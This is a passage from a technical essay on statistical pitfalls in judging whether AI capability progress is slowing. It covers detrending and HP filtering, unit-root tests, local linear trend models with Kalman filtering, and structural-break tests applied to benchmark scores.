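With λ = 1,600, the HP filter produces a false cycle about 30 quarters long, or seven and a half years, which is a plausible length for a business cycle. With λ = 16, the false cycle lasts between nine and ten periods. The analyst sets its length by choosing λ, whereas the length of the false cycle from subtracting a straight line depends on the amount of data.

Hamilton showed the effect with US stock prices and consumer spending from 1950 to 2016. Quarterly changes in either series were almost unpredictable from their own past. After HP filtering, each series was very predictable from its own past and from the other.

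Hamilton also objected to the usual λ. The filter is optimal if the deviations from trend and the changes in the trend's slope are both independent random numbers, and λ is the ratio of their variances. In a 2017 column, Hamilton estimated λ from data under that assumption and reported values close to 1 for every economic and financial series examined.

Harvey and Jaeger (1993) recommended estimating how smooth the trend is instead of assuming a value. *An Exploration of Trend-Cycle Decomposition Methodologies in Simulated Data* (Hodrick, 2020) reports that their estimated cycle for American output was much like the cycle from the Hodrick-Prescott (HP) filter, but that the two cycles differed for Australian output.

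### Hamilton's alternative and the replies

Hamilton proposed forecasting each value from the four most recent values available two years earlier and calling the forecast error the cycle. For a random walk, this amounts to taking the two-year change.

In a comment on Hamilton's paper, Moura (2022) replied that Hamilton's alternative has the same defect, because applying it to a random walk also produces a highly predictable cycle. For a random walk, the trend is the value from eight quarters before, so it runs two years late and the cycle is the two-year change. By the formula for overlapping changes in the previous section, neighbouring two-year changes in quarterly data have a correlation of 7/8, which makes the cycle predictable.

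Hodrick tested both filters on simulated series of 289 quarters, with 5,000 simulations for each process. The table lists the average correlation between the estimated cycle and the true one.

| Simulated process | HP filter | Hamilton's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Smooth trend plus a separate cycle | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Drifting growth rate plus a separate cycle | 0.65 | 0.51 |

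The first row favours Hamilton's filter almost by construction, because a random walk has no separate cycle and Hodrick defined one using a version of Hamilton's definition. Even so, the ranking of the filters depends on the process that generates the series. Hodrick concluded that analysts should choose a filter based on what they already believe about the series, but analysts of AI progress usually disagree about that.

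*The boosted HP filter is more general than you might think* (Mei, Phillips and Shi, 2022) defends a version of the HP filter that is applied repeatedly to its own residuals, so that the trend picks up more of the lasting movement. On American output, both the standard and boosted filters showed a trough in every recession. An autoregression with four lags put output at a record height above trend in the third quarter of 2020, just after the pandemic slump, because its trend fell one quarter late. That delay suggests the autoregression was forecasting one quarter ahead. Hamilton recommends eight, so the example is not a direct test of his method.

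Pollock rejects the charge that the HP filter creates false cycles. The residuals never contain more of any cycle than the original data did, so the filter can't add or amplify cycles. A random walk already contains fluctuations of every length, and the filter removes the slowest. Kaiser and Maravall, in *Estimation of the business cycle*, also call the charge unwarranted. Pollock concedes that the filter makes fluctuations look more regular than they are, and he accepts the word "spurious" for cycles around a straight line fitted to a random walk.

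This disagreement is partly about words. Pollock is right that the fluctuations were in the data, but a reader who sees a cycle expects a high point to lead to a fall, and in a random walk it does not. That false expectation is what misleads readers when they judge a slowdown. Pollock's stronger argument is that real economies are not random walks, because they run into capacity limits and recover from slumps. It is much less clear whether anything similar keeps AI progress on a fixed path.

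### The newest estimates change most

In the middle of a series, a trend estimate uses scores from both sides. At the end it has only earlier scores to use, so the newest score has more influence on the trend. For a line fitted to ten scores, the last score has a weight of 35% in the fitted value at its own date, compared with 10% for the fifth or sixth. For an HP filter with λ = 1,600 on a long series, Hamilton's formulas imply weights of about 20% at the end and 6% in the middle.

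Claims of a slowdown are about the newest models, and later data will change the estimates for those models the most. The next table shows the results of refitting the line to the random-walk version of the example as each new score arrives.

| Scores available | Fitted slope | Release 4 compared with the line | Release 8 compared with the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.1 | −0.8 | −2.3 |
| 9 | 4.8 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
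| 10 | 4.5 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

When the eighth model comes out, it appears to be more than two points below the fitted trend. Two releases later, the same score is slightly above the trend, because the later models also scored lower than expected and flattened the line. The fourth model's estimated distance from the trend changes by only 0.3 points.

Hamilton found the same thing in stock prices. An HP trend fitted to the whole record is nearly flat through the 2000s, so the booms and crashes look temporary. When Hamilton estimated the trend at each date from earlier data alone, it rose in the expansions and fell in the recessions. The whole-record trend for early 2009 reflects the later recovery in prices, which nobody could have known about at the time. Kaiser and Maravall, who defend the filter on other grounds, list the size of the revisions to the trend as later data arrive as one of its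 two serious drawbacks.

One remedy is to estimate the trend without the scores being examined. *A Synthetic Business Cycle Approach to Counterfactual Analysis with Nonstationary Macroeconomic Data* (2025) extends an economy's trend past the date of an event to estimate what would have happened without it, so it requires a filter that uses only past data. Anthropic similarly compared Claude Mythos Preview with a line fitted to earlier models.

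Such a comparison does not change as new models arrive, but it still depends on the line being right. In the example, a line through the first seven scores predicts 135 for the eighth model, which scores 131. Of that 4-point shortfall, 3 points are the true shock, and 1 point arises because a run of earlier good shocks made the line too steep.

### A straight line through a curve

A series needs no shocks at all to produce a false turning point. Suppose gains shrink evenly from 6 points to 2 over ten releases. The scores never fall, and the slowdown has no starting date. The residuals from a straight line are

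−3, −1, +0.5, +1.5, +2, +2, +1.5, +0.5, −1, −3

The residuals look like a boom that peaked in the middle and then reversed. The peak's position depends only on where the chart begins and ends. If the analyst adds five more releases of the same kind, the peak moves later. A series that speeds up evenly leaves residuals that look like a slump and recovery.

Subtracting a straight line from percentage scores can produce a false cycle even when capability grows steadily. A line fitted to the six ARC-AGI scores in the first section's table leaves residuals of −8.7, −0.6, +8.5, +9.5, +1.6 and −10.3 points. Performance seems to fall from well above trend to well below it, but the line's value for the last model is 108%, which no model can score.

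A curved trend helps only if it has the right shape. LibreTexts' *Eliminating Trend Components* notes that least squares does not estimate how many powers of time to include, so the statistician has to choose. Adding a squared term would remove the false boom from the evenly slowing series, but on a random walk it only shortens the false cycle. This is because each extra power of time raises the minimum number of sign changes in the residuals by one.

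The next table matches the main kinds of series with the artefact that each treatment tends to produce.

| True process | Gains | Residuals from a straight line | HP or similar smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight trend plus noise | False reversals between neighbours, autocorrelation −0.5 | Little distortion | Slow false waves in the trend if it is too flexible |
| Random walk with drift | None | False cycle, about 0.8 of the sample long | False cycle whose length depends on λ |
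| Lasting shocks plus noise | Partial reversals, autocorrelation −1/(q + 2) | Slow false cycle with a zigzag on top | Shorter false cycle with a zigzag on top |
| Steady bend | None, since gains change evenly | False turning point in mid-sample | Distortion near the two ends |
| Steady capability on a percentage scale | False slowdown near the ceiling | False peak and reversal | Trend flattens near the ceiling |
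| One sudden drop in slope | None, though noise may hide the drop | False boom that peaks near the break | Slowdown seems to start before the break |

### Tests for a unit root

Choosing the right column requires knowing whether shocks last. Statisticians say that a series whose shocks last has a unit root, and they have two standard tests for it. The Dickey–Fuller test fits the equation

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = a + bt + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

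If φ is zero, a high score has no effect on the next gain, so shocks last. If φ is negative, scores tend to return to the trend, and at φ = −1 they return fully by the next release. The test's null hypothesis is that shocks last, and it is rejected only if φ is clearly negative. The t-statistic does not follow the usual distribution, so with a trend in the equation, the 5% cut-off is about −3.4 in long series and about −4.1 with nine gains.

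The KPSS test, named after the initials of its four authors, starts from the opposite assumption, that the series scatters around its trend. It adds up the residuals from a fitted line as it goes along, to give running totals Sₜ, and calculates

KPSS = ΣSₜ² / (n²σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the residuals, which analysts usually adjust for correlation between neighbouring residuals. Residuals that stay positive or negative for long stretches produce large totals, and a value above 0.146 rejects the assumption at the 5% level.

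The ten numbers of the example give these results, depending on whether they are noise or lasting shocks.

| Test | Trend plus noise | Random walk with drift | 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickey–Fuller | −2.7 | −0.7 | below −4.1 |
| KPSS, no adjustment | 0.140 | 0.192 | above 0.146 |
| KPSS, adjusted for adjacent residuals | 0.145 | 0.134 | above 0.146 |

The Dickey–Fuller test fails to reject lasting shocks in either series, even though one has none. The unadjusted KPSS test classifies both correctly, but narrowly. The adjusted KPSS test fails to reject a return to trend in either series, and the random walk looks slightly more stable than the series that does return to its trend.

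Thirty observations would not help much. *Nonstationarity I*, a textbook chapter on trends, explains that when shocks are permanent, the estimated share of a shock that survives to the next period averages only about 1 − 5.3/T with T observations. That is 0.47 for T = 10 and 0.82 for T = 30. So with thirty releases, a random walk typically appears to lose almost a fifth of every shock by the next release. These figures are for an equation without a trend, and including one makes the bias worse.

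Measurement noise also makes the basic Dickey–Fuller test reject the hypothesis of lasting shocks too often, because the reversals the noise creates in the gains look like a return to trend. Analysts usually correct for this by adding earlier gains to the equation, but each one removes an observation and adds a coefficient to estimate, which is a serious problem in a series of only ten observations.

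Unit-root tests can miss a slow drift in the growth rate even in very long records. Hodrick simulated output with a growth rate that followed a random walk in very small steps, then tested the growth rate for a unit root using four lagged terms. The test rejected the unit root in all 5,000 simulations, each 289 quarters long, although every series contained one. The same test could just as easily miss a slow drift in the pace of AI progress.

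Converting the scores to daily data does not help either because, as Pollock notes, more frequent observation makes the return to trend look weaker from one point to the next. Pollock suggests counting how often the series crosses its trend. The number of crossings grows in proportion to the length of the record if the series returns to trend, but only in proportion to the square root of the length if it is a random walk. The example has four crossings with noise and two with lasting shocks. Any series has at least two, so the count does little to distinguish the two cases.

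These tests rarely settle the matter, so Pollock prefers to ask whether a random walk is an acceptable model for the purpose. With a short AI series, an analyst can forecast the next score both ways and wait for the next release. After the tenth release in the random-walk example, the two forecasts are 144 and 140. That gap is nearly twice a typical shock, so one more release may be more informative than any of the tests.

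## Structural time-series models

Differencing works best when shocks last and detrending when they do not, but ten releases are seldom enough to tell which case applies. A structural time-series model includes a trend, lasting shocks and measurement noise and estimates the size of each, so the analyst does not have to choose between the two methods.

### Three equations

The standard version, the local linear trend model, has one equation each for the score, the level and the slope:

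yₜ = μₜ + eₜ

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + βₜ₋₁ + uₜ

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + wₜ

Analysts observe only the score y. The level μ is what a model would score if testers made no errors, and the slope β is the amount that a typical release adds. As before, e is measurement noise and u is a lasting shock. The new term, w, is a change in the slope, so a real slowdown is a negative w or a run of them. A u of three points raises every later score by three, while a w of three points raises the next score by three, the one after by six, and so on.

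All three terms are independent and average zero, and each has its own variance. Setting some of the variances to zero gives the models from earlier sections.

| Noise, Var(e) | Lasting shocks, Var(u) | Slope changes, Var(w) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0 | 0 | straight line with noise |
| 0 | positive | 0 | random walk with drift |
| positive | positive | 0 | lasting shocks plus noise, constant slope |
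| positive | 0 | positive | smooth curve that bends gradually |

The last row is the model behind the Hodrick–Prescott filter. Without a slope, the model becomes the local level model, which Koopman uses to introduce the method.

### Predict, compare, update

At each release, the Kalman filter predicts the new score by adding the slope to its last estimate of the level. The difference between the actual score and the prediction is the surprise. The filter then sets its new estimate of the level part of the way from the prediction to the actual score.

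The fraction K that it moves depends on how uncertain the prediction is compared with the test. Suppose the slope is known and constant, and measure all variances in units of the noise variance s². If the old estimate of the level has an error variance of P, the prediction has a variance of P + q, because a new lasting shock may have arrived. Then

K = (P + q) / (P + q + 1)

and the error variance after the update is K. In a long series K settles down, so P = K, which gives K² + qK − q = 0 and

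K = ½(√(q² + 4q) − q)

| q | Change in the estimated level after a 10-point surprise | Standard error of the level, as a share of s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 0.95 |

When q is 0.1, most of the surprise in a new score is probably noise, so the estimate moves by only about a quarter of the surprise. The estimate is a weighted average of the scores, with 27% of the weight on the latest, 20% on the one before and 14% on the one before that. When q is 1, these weights are 62%, 24% and 9%.

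At the eighth release in the ten-release example, the score fell from 126 to 125, but the estimated level rose. With a known slope of 4 and q = 1, the estimated level after the seventh release is 125.7, so the prediction for the eighth is 129.7 and the surprise is −4.7. The estimate moves down from the prediction by 62% of that, to 126.8, which is still 1.1 points higher than before. It would have fallen only if the score had been at least 6.5 points below the prediction. With q = 0.1, the estimate rises from 125.3 to 128.1, very close to the true value of 128. The lower q suits this series better because the series contains no lasting shocks.

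These weights follow from the pattern of reversals in the gains. If the slope is constant, the gains follow the first-order moving average described earlier. Their lag-1 autocorrelation is −1/(q + 2), and the moving-average coefficient θ equals K − 1. The more strongly the gains reverse, the less the estimate should respond to a new score. If the slope drifts, the gains drift with it, and only the differences between successive gains are stable. But differencing twice exaggerates the reversals. For a straight line with noise, the second differences have a lag-1 autocorrelation of −2/3.

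The filter uses only the scores released so far. A second calculation, the smoother, works backwards from the last release and revises each earlier estimate using the scores that came after it. In the example with q = 0.1, the ninth and tenth scores were 1.1 and 1.8 points below their predictions, so the smoother lowers the estimate for the eighth release from 128.1 to 127.6. In the middle of a long series, a score has a weight of 16% in the smoothed estimate of its own level, compared with 27% when it is the newest.

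### Fitting the model to AI scores

AI data do not arrive as one equally precise score per quarter, but the equations can be adapted to them.

The model can use each score's error bars to set a separate noise variance for that score. If the prediction for a time horizon has a standard error of half a doubling and the new measurement has a 95% interval one doubling wide, K is 0.79. If the interval is 3.7 doublings wide, as for Claude Opus 4.6, K is about 0.22. Current practice mostly discards this information. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) points out that METR's trend regression treats the estimated horizons as if they were the true ones. The published intervals need adjusting first, though, because they include errors that AI models share. Counting those errors as noise in each score would make q look too small and the trend too smooth.

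The intervals can also be too narrow. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from METR's 228 tasks. One of their models accounts for the fact that a system's repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so ten such attempts carry less information than ten independent ones.

In their results, the difficulty of tasks for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but elsewhere it rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A local linear trend fitted to log horizons could show the slope rising as models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range and falling afterwards, even if underlying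 capability grew steadily. Converting the horizons to difficulty before fitting the trend would avoid this.

Uneven release dates change the prediction step, because more can happen in a longer gap. Over a gap of Δ, the variance of the level grows by Δ·Var(u) + Δ³·Var(w)/3 and that of the slope by Δ·Var(w), where Var(u) and Var(w) are now measured per unit of time. If q is 1 for quarterly releases and the slope is constant, an AI model released two weeks after the previous one gets a K of 0.44, and one released a year after gets 0.82. Two close releases therefore can't produce the wild annual rates described earlier.

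Models released on the same day need two updates with no prediction between them. If their errors are independent and equally large, this is the same as one update using their average and half the noise variance. At q = 1, K rises from 0.62 to 0.76. This treats the models as two measurements of the same level, which may be wrong if one laboratory is usually ahead of the other. An extra term for each developer deals with that:

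score = shared level + developer effect + noise

The laboratory effects must average zero. Otherwise, the fit would be equally good with every effect one point higher and the level one point lower. Small and large models from one laboratory need separate effects, or switches between them will look like noise.

A model can also fit one shared trend to several benchmarks. Each benchmark has its own starting point and its own sensitivity to the shared level, and the analyst fixes both for one benchmark to set the scale. Using two equally sensitive benchmarks with independent errors halves the effective noise variance, which doubles q. Shared errors, such as those from a faulty provider, do not average out. Percentage scores need an S-curve relating the level to the score. The filter's formulas are then only approximate, so analysts usually use simulation.

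### What happened with technology costs

The best test of structural time-series models on technological progress is Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), which predates the current AI boom. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing and beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. Their basic model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift.

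They tested it by pretending to stand at each past date, estimating the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. If the model is right and m changes go into the estimate, the average squared error at a horizon of τ years, in units of the estimated variance of yearly changes, should be

((m − 1) / (m − 3)) · (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks and the τ²/m term from error in the estimated drift. With five changes, drift error contributes more to the forecast error than new shocks do at any horizon beyond five years.

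The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond therefore allowed neighbouring changes to be correlated, using the same first-order moving average as above. The errors fitted best with θ = 0.63, which gives neighbouring changes a correlation of +0.45. Simulations of the whole exercise were consistent with that value of θ and strongly inconsistent with zero.

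Lasting shocks and independent noise can only produce a θ between −1 and 0, so they can't explain a positive one. One cause may be that many of the costs were averages over a year. Averaging a random walk over each year gives its yearly changes an autocorrelation close to 0.25, equivalent to a θ of 0.27. The separate estimates for each technology also average 0.27 once eight extreme ones are left out. The higher value needed to match the forecast errors, 0.63, is harder to explain. A drifting slope would add positive autocorrelation, but Farmer and Lafond's forecasts kept improving as they used more history, up to 16 years, and older data should have made them worse if slopes changed quickly. AI scores come from tests of separate models, not yearly averages, so there is little reason to apply 0.63 to them.

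Another of their findings may carry over better. Technologies that improved faster also varied more, and the standard deviation of the yearly changes was roughly three quarters of the average change. If the changes are normally distributed, a technology improves at less than half its average pace in about one year out of four, even when the underlying slope stays the same.

### Few applications to AI so far

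Hardly anyone has published structural time-series models of AI capabilities, although standard software supports them. TensorFlow's *tfp.sts.LocalLinearTrend* lets users set priors for how much the level and slope change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, describes Epoch AI and METR as tracking trends in capabilities and compute and extrapolating them. Epoch AI looked for acceleration by comparing several fixed curves on data not used to fit them. Ho and colleagues called their method for detecting accelerations ad hoc and suggested borrowing better ones from time-series research.

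The closest thing to a structural model is *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, which estimates task difficulties, model abilities and the trend in ability together, so uncertainty about the abilities carries over into the trend. But the trend has to follow a fixed curve, and the analysis tries four: a straight line on the log scale, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fit the past data about equally well.

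The straight line reaches a time horizon of 125 years in July 2032 on average (95% interval June 2031 to October 2033), and the quadratic reaches it in December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032). Both intervals are fairly narrow, and they barely overlap. A local linear trend would replace the choice of curve with a slope that can drift, and its single forecast interval would widen quickly the further ahead it forecasts. It could also follow the bend that appears when the analysis adds models older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a bend that a single smooth curve fits poorly.

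### When the estimated variance is exactly zero

The variances must be estimated from the data, and in short series the usual estimate of the variance of lasting shocks is often exactly zero. This happens because the best-fitting value is sometimes negative, which a variance can't be. In the ten-release example, the gains have a variance of 94/9 and a lag-1 covariance of −53/9. Solving for the variance of lasting shocks gives 94/9 − 2 × 53/9, or about −1.3, so the estimate is set to zero. Statisticians call this the pile-up problem because a large share of estimates pile up at zero.

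*Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (Stock and Watson, 1998) measures how often this happens with two versions of maximum likelihood, a method that picks the values that make the data most probable. The profile version estimates the starting level along with the other parameters, and the marginal version averages over the level's possible values. The results apply to long series with no slope. The table converts them to ten releases as a rough guide, and its first row uses figures from Shephard and Harvey (1990).

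| True q | Estimated as zero, profile version | Estimated as zero, marginal version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 66% |
| 0.09 | 81% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 13% |

So even when a typical lasting shock is half the size of a typical measurement error (q = 0.25), the profile version finds no lasting shocks about two-thirds of the time.

On the ten-release example, the profile version estimates q as exactly zero, which happens to be correct, and the marginal version estimates it as about 0.9. Neither estimate means much, because the likelihood is almost flat. In the marginal version, the likelihood at q = 0 is 62% of its maximum, and the likelihood for a pure random walk is 47% of it. If the same ten numbers are lasting shocks, both versions estimate the measurement noise as exactly zero. Estimates can pile up at zero measurement noise too, and every wobble in the scores would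 then count as real.

If the variance of the slope is estimated as zero, the model's growth rate is constant and it can't show a slowdown. Stock and Watson applied the model to the growth of American output per person from 1947 to 1995. The profile version gave constant growth of 1.8% a year. They then corrected for the pile-up by running a standard test of whether the growth rate is stable and finding the variance at which half of all simulated series would give a lower test result than the real series. Their largest corrected estimate of the variance implied that growth fell from 2.25% a year in the 1950s to 1.36% in the early 1990s. None of their tests could reject constant growth even at the 10% level, so the data were compatible with both a large slowdown and no slowdown.

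Corrections can also overstate how much a trend varies. *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams estimates of the natural rate* examines a well-known interest-rate model that applied Stock and Watson's method to a wrongly specified equation. In simulations where the true variance was zero, the procedure produced far too much variation in the trend.

Outside information helps more than a better estimator. Suppose testers know from repeated measurements that the noise in the ten-release example has a standard deviation of 2.3. This knowledge lowers the likelihood of q = 10, relative to the best value, from 62% to about 2%, because lasting shocks that large would have moved the scores much more. It does little to rule out small values, however, and q = 0 is still about two thirds as likely as the best value. The result therefore depends heavily on the prior for the size of lasting shocks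 and slope changes, perhaps based on earlier benchmarks, and analysts should publish that prior.

### Shocks and noise that move together

So far the time-series model has assumed that lasting shocks and noise are independent, but they may be correlated. The correlation will be positive if a laboratory tunes its most important new AI models to do well on popular benchmarks, because large real advances will then come with inflated scores. It will be negative if testers' agent software does not yet suit a new kind of AI model, because the largest advances will then be understated at first.

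The scores alone can't reveal this correlation. Morley, Nelson and Zivot (2001), in *Why Are Beveridge-Nelson and Unobserved-Component Decompositions of GDP So Different?*, show why for a random walk plus noise. Let c be the covariance between the shock and the noise at the same release. The gains then have

variance = Var(u) + 2Var(e) + 2c

lag-1 covariance = −Var(e) − c

That makes two equations for three unknowns. Adding twice the covariance to the variance gives Var(u), the size of lasting shocks, but the data determine only the sum of Var(e) and c. Suppose the gains have a variance of 12 and a covariance of −4, so Var(u) is 4. The noise variance could then be 4 with no correlation (c = 0), 2 with a positive correlation (c = 2) or 6 with a negative one (c = −2).

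| Noise variance | Correlation of shocks and noise | K | Standard error of the current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.71 | 0.62 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 6 | −0.41 | 0.62 | 2.1 |

The best estimate of the current level is the same in every row. Beveridge and Nelson (1981) defined the trend as the forecast for the distant future, minus the growth expected in between. That forecast depends only on the pattern of the gains, which is identical in the three cases. The Kalman filter gives the same number. But the estimate's uncertainty triples from the first row to the last, so an analyst who assumes independence may be overconfident or underconfident.

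The assumption that shocks to the trend and to temporary deviations are independent matters more when those deviations last for several periods, because it then restricts the pattern of the gains. The Beveridge–Nelson method attributed most movements in American output to its trend, while structural models attributed them to the business cycle. Morley and colleagues traced this conflict to the independence assumption. Under this assumption, output from 1947 to 1998 had a smooth trend and large cycles lasting nearly eight years. When they instead estimated the correlation between trend and cycle shocks, it was −0.91, the trend shocks were almost twice as large, and the cycles became small and short. A test narrowly rejected independence (p = 0.048). Morley and colleagues suggest that a negative correlation could arise when an invention such as the internet raises the economy's long-run path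 at once but actual output takes time to catch up.

### The probability that the pace has fallen

A structural model can be used to estimate the probability that progress is slower than it was a year ago. The smoother estimates the slope at every date, so the analyst can subtract last year's slope from the current one. The two estimates share much of their error, so the standard error of the difference has to come from the model, not from two separate error bars. For an estimated difference D with standard error S, the probability that the slope has fallen is Φ(−D/S). When the variances are also uncertain, the analyst draws many sets of variances and slopes from the posterior distribution and calculates the share in which the current slope is lower than last year's.

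The next table does this for the ten-release example, in which the true slope is constant. It compares the slope going into the tenth release with the slope going into the sixth, a year earlier if releases are quarterly. It uses the smooth-curve version of the model with a noise variance of 5.

| Assumed typical slope change per release | Estimated change over the year | Probability of any fall | Probability of a fall of at least 1 point, before and after seeing the scores |
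|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | −0.04 | 58% | almost 0, almost 0 |
| 0.5 points | −0.4 | 70% | 16%, 26% |
| 1 point | −0.4 | 61% | 31%, 33% |

The middle row shows a 70% chance that progress has slowed, but the chance was already 50% before the model had any data, because a slope that drifts at random is as likely to fall as to rise. The 90% interval for the change in slope runs from −1.9 to +1.0 points per release, so the slope could have almost halved or risen by a quarter.

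The probability of any fall includes falls too small to matter, so it is better to report the probability of a fall of a stated size. A fall of one point per release would be a quarter of the true pace. The scores raise the probability of such a fall from 16% to 26% in the middle row. They hardly change it in the last row, where it comes almost entirely from the assumption that slopes change a lot.

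## Testing for a change of pace in a short series

For the ten releases, the structural model's result depended heavily on how much the analyst expected slopes to change. A break test needs no such prior. The analyst calculates how often steady progress plus noise would produce a slowdown at least as large as the one in the data, and conventionally rejects steady progress if this would happen less than 5% of the time.

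### One split, three answers

Lines fitted to the first five and the last five scores have slopes of 5.4 and 3.3. Their squared residuals add up to 11.2 and 9.9, or 21.1 in total. Ten scores minus four fitted quantities leaves six degrees of freedom, so the residual variance is 21.1/6 = 3.52. Within each half, the squared distances of the releases from their midpoint add up to 10, which gives the difference between the slopes a standard error of √(3.52 × (1/10 + 1/10)) = 0.84. The test statistic is

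t = (3.3 − 5.4) / 0.84 = −2.50

With six degrees of freedom, steady progress produces a t-statistic beyond ±2.45 only 5% of the time. The apparent slowdown is statistically significant at the 5% level, even though the true slope is 4 throughout.

But the two lines don't meet. Halfway between the fifth and sixth releases, the first line stands at 122.3 and the second at 119.0, so this model combines its slowdown with a sudden loss of more than three points. The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, covers both changes at once. It compares the squared residuals from one line through all ten scores (49.95) with those from two lines:

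F = ((49.95 − 21.1) / 2) / (21.1 / 6) = 4.10

The 5% threshold is 5.14, so the joint test does not reject steady progress (p = 0.075).

A third model is a hinge, which lets the slope change but forces the two lines to meet. With the hinge halfway between the fifth and sixth releases, the slope falls from 4.9 to 2.8, and the t-statistic for the change is −2.35. The threshold for seven degrees of freedom is 2.36, so the slowdown is not quite statistically significant.

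The right model depends on which changes are plausible. A jump in level is a lasting shock, like the one that came with Claude Mythos Preview. An upward jump is plausible when a new method is introduced. A downward jump is much harder to explain, because laboratories can still build their earlier models. Its most likely cause is a change in the test. If the test has stayed the same, a hinge is usually the better model of a slowdown.

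### Choosing the date after seeing the scores

All three calculations assume that the analyst chose the midpoint before seeing the scores. In practice, people look at a chart, notice where it seems to bend, and test that date. The next table shows what happens if the analyst tries a hinge at each release from the third to the eighth.

| Hinge at release | Estimated change in slope | t |
|---|---|---|
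| 3 | −2.3 | −1.4 |
| 4 | −2.4 | −2.5 |
| 5 | −2.2 | −2.7 |
| 6 | −1.8 | −1.9 |
| 7 | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| 8 | −1.4 | −0.8 |

Two of the six dates pass the usual threshold of 2.36. An analyst who reported only the fifth release would give a p-value of 0.03.

Six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. These six tests share most of their data, so the real rate is lower, roughly one in seven, but still nearly three times the intended 5%. Someone who runs all six tests on each of three unrelated benchmarks has more than a one-in-three chance of finding a false change of pace in at least one benchmark.

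The remedy is to take the largest statistic over all the dates and compare it with what a search would find under steady progress. Richard Quandt proposed this in 1960, but Donald Andrews provided a general theory of how large the maximum should be only in 1993 (Casini and Perron, 2018, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*). For a change in one coefficient, with the first and last 15% of dates excluded, Andrews's threshold for the squared statistic is about 8.7, compared with 3.8 for a date fixed in advance. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) calls such thresholds more "honest".

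Andrews's result applies to long series. Hansen (2012) notes in *Structural Breaks* that it also requires explanatory variables whose behaviour is stable over time. A time trend is not stable in that sense, so analysts of trends usually find the threshold by simulation. The threshold is about 3.2 for a hinge search over the six dates in the table, with independent normal errors. The largest value in the example is only 2.7, so the search no longer detects the false slowdown.

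Searches for a break leave out the ends of the series because a line through one or two scores can have almost any slope. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) excludes the first and last tenth of the record and advises caution about any break estimated near the ends. This limits the usefulness of such searches for studying AI, because most claims of a slowdown concern the latest two or three models.

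Taking the date from a famous event does not solve the problem if the event is famous because scores changed after it. Testing again after every release also raises the chance of a false positive. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, tested 432 overlapping temperature records, one ending in each month from 1990 to 2025, and set the threshold by simulating the largest result across all of them. An analyst who tests for a change in AI progress each time a new model is released needs a similar correction.

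### A significant break may not be a break

Vera-Valdés also proves that if growth speeds up continuously, a break test will eventually reject a constant slope and give a date for the break, even though nothing happened on that date. A gradual slowdown causes the same problem. In the evenly slowing series from the discussion of detrending, the best-fitting hinge is in the middle of the chart. A rejection is evidence against a constant slope, but the date needs other evidence, such as a known change in how laboratories train their models.

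Even when a real break exists, its date can be very uncertain. Casini and Perron report that common confidence intervals for the date are too narrow when the break is small. Intervals from a more reliable method can cover the entire record.

A series may also contain more than one break. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their method compares every way of dividing the series into segments of at least a minimum length and selects the division with the smallest sum of squared residuals. To decide how many breaks to keep, the analyst can test for one break, then for a second within the resulting segments, and continue until a test fails to reject the hypothesis of no further break.

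This sequence can stop too early. If progress slows for a year and then returns to its old pace, the first and third segments have the same slope, and a test for a single break may detect neither change. Casini and Perron therefore recommend starting with a test of no breaks against any number up to a limit, such as five. They also cite a finding that estimating breaks one at a time, a common shortcut that works in many other models, can fail for breaks in a linear trend. Ten releases provide little data for any of these methods, since three segments would contain only three or four scores each.

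### What BIC does and does not prevent

Many analysts choose between a straight line and a broken one with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For normal errors, and leaving out constants, it is

BIC = n·ln(SSR/n) + p·ln(n)

where SSR is the sum of squared residuals, n the number of scores and p the number of fitted quantities. The model with the lowest value wins. The second term is a charge for complexity, so BIC stops an analyst from adding breaks merely because each one improves the fit.

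In the ten-release example, the best hinge lowers the first term of BIC from 16.1 to 8.8. It adds two parameters, the change in slope and its date, which increase the penalty by 2 × ln(10) = 4.6. The first term falls by more than the penalty rises, so BIC selects the hinge even though the slowdown is false.

BIC does not control how often steady progress is mistaken for a change of pace. With ten scores, its penalty for adding a hinge is equivalent to requiring the largest t to exceed only 2.02, which happens roughly one time in five when progress is steady. Failing to count the hinge's date as a fitted parameter lowers this threshold to 1.35. The threshold rises as the record grows, reaching 2.85 with 54 scores. That is closer to the 3.11 that Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, obtained by simulation for a temperature record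 of that length.

BIC also depends on the analyst's noise model. When Beaulieu and colleagues deliberately treated neighbouring errors in the temperature record as independent, the procedure found several spurious changes after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012. These disappeared when the model allowed for autocorrelation. BIC also does not account for how many benchmarks the analyst tried before choosing this one. Casini and Perron note that in simulations, sequential tests estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria did.

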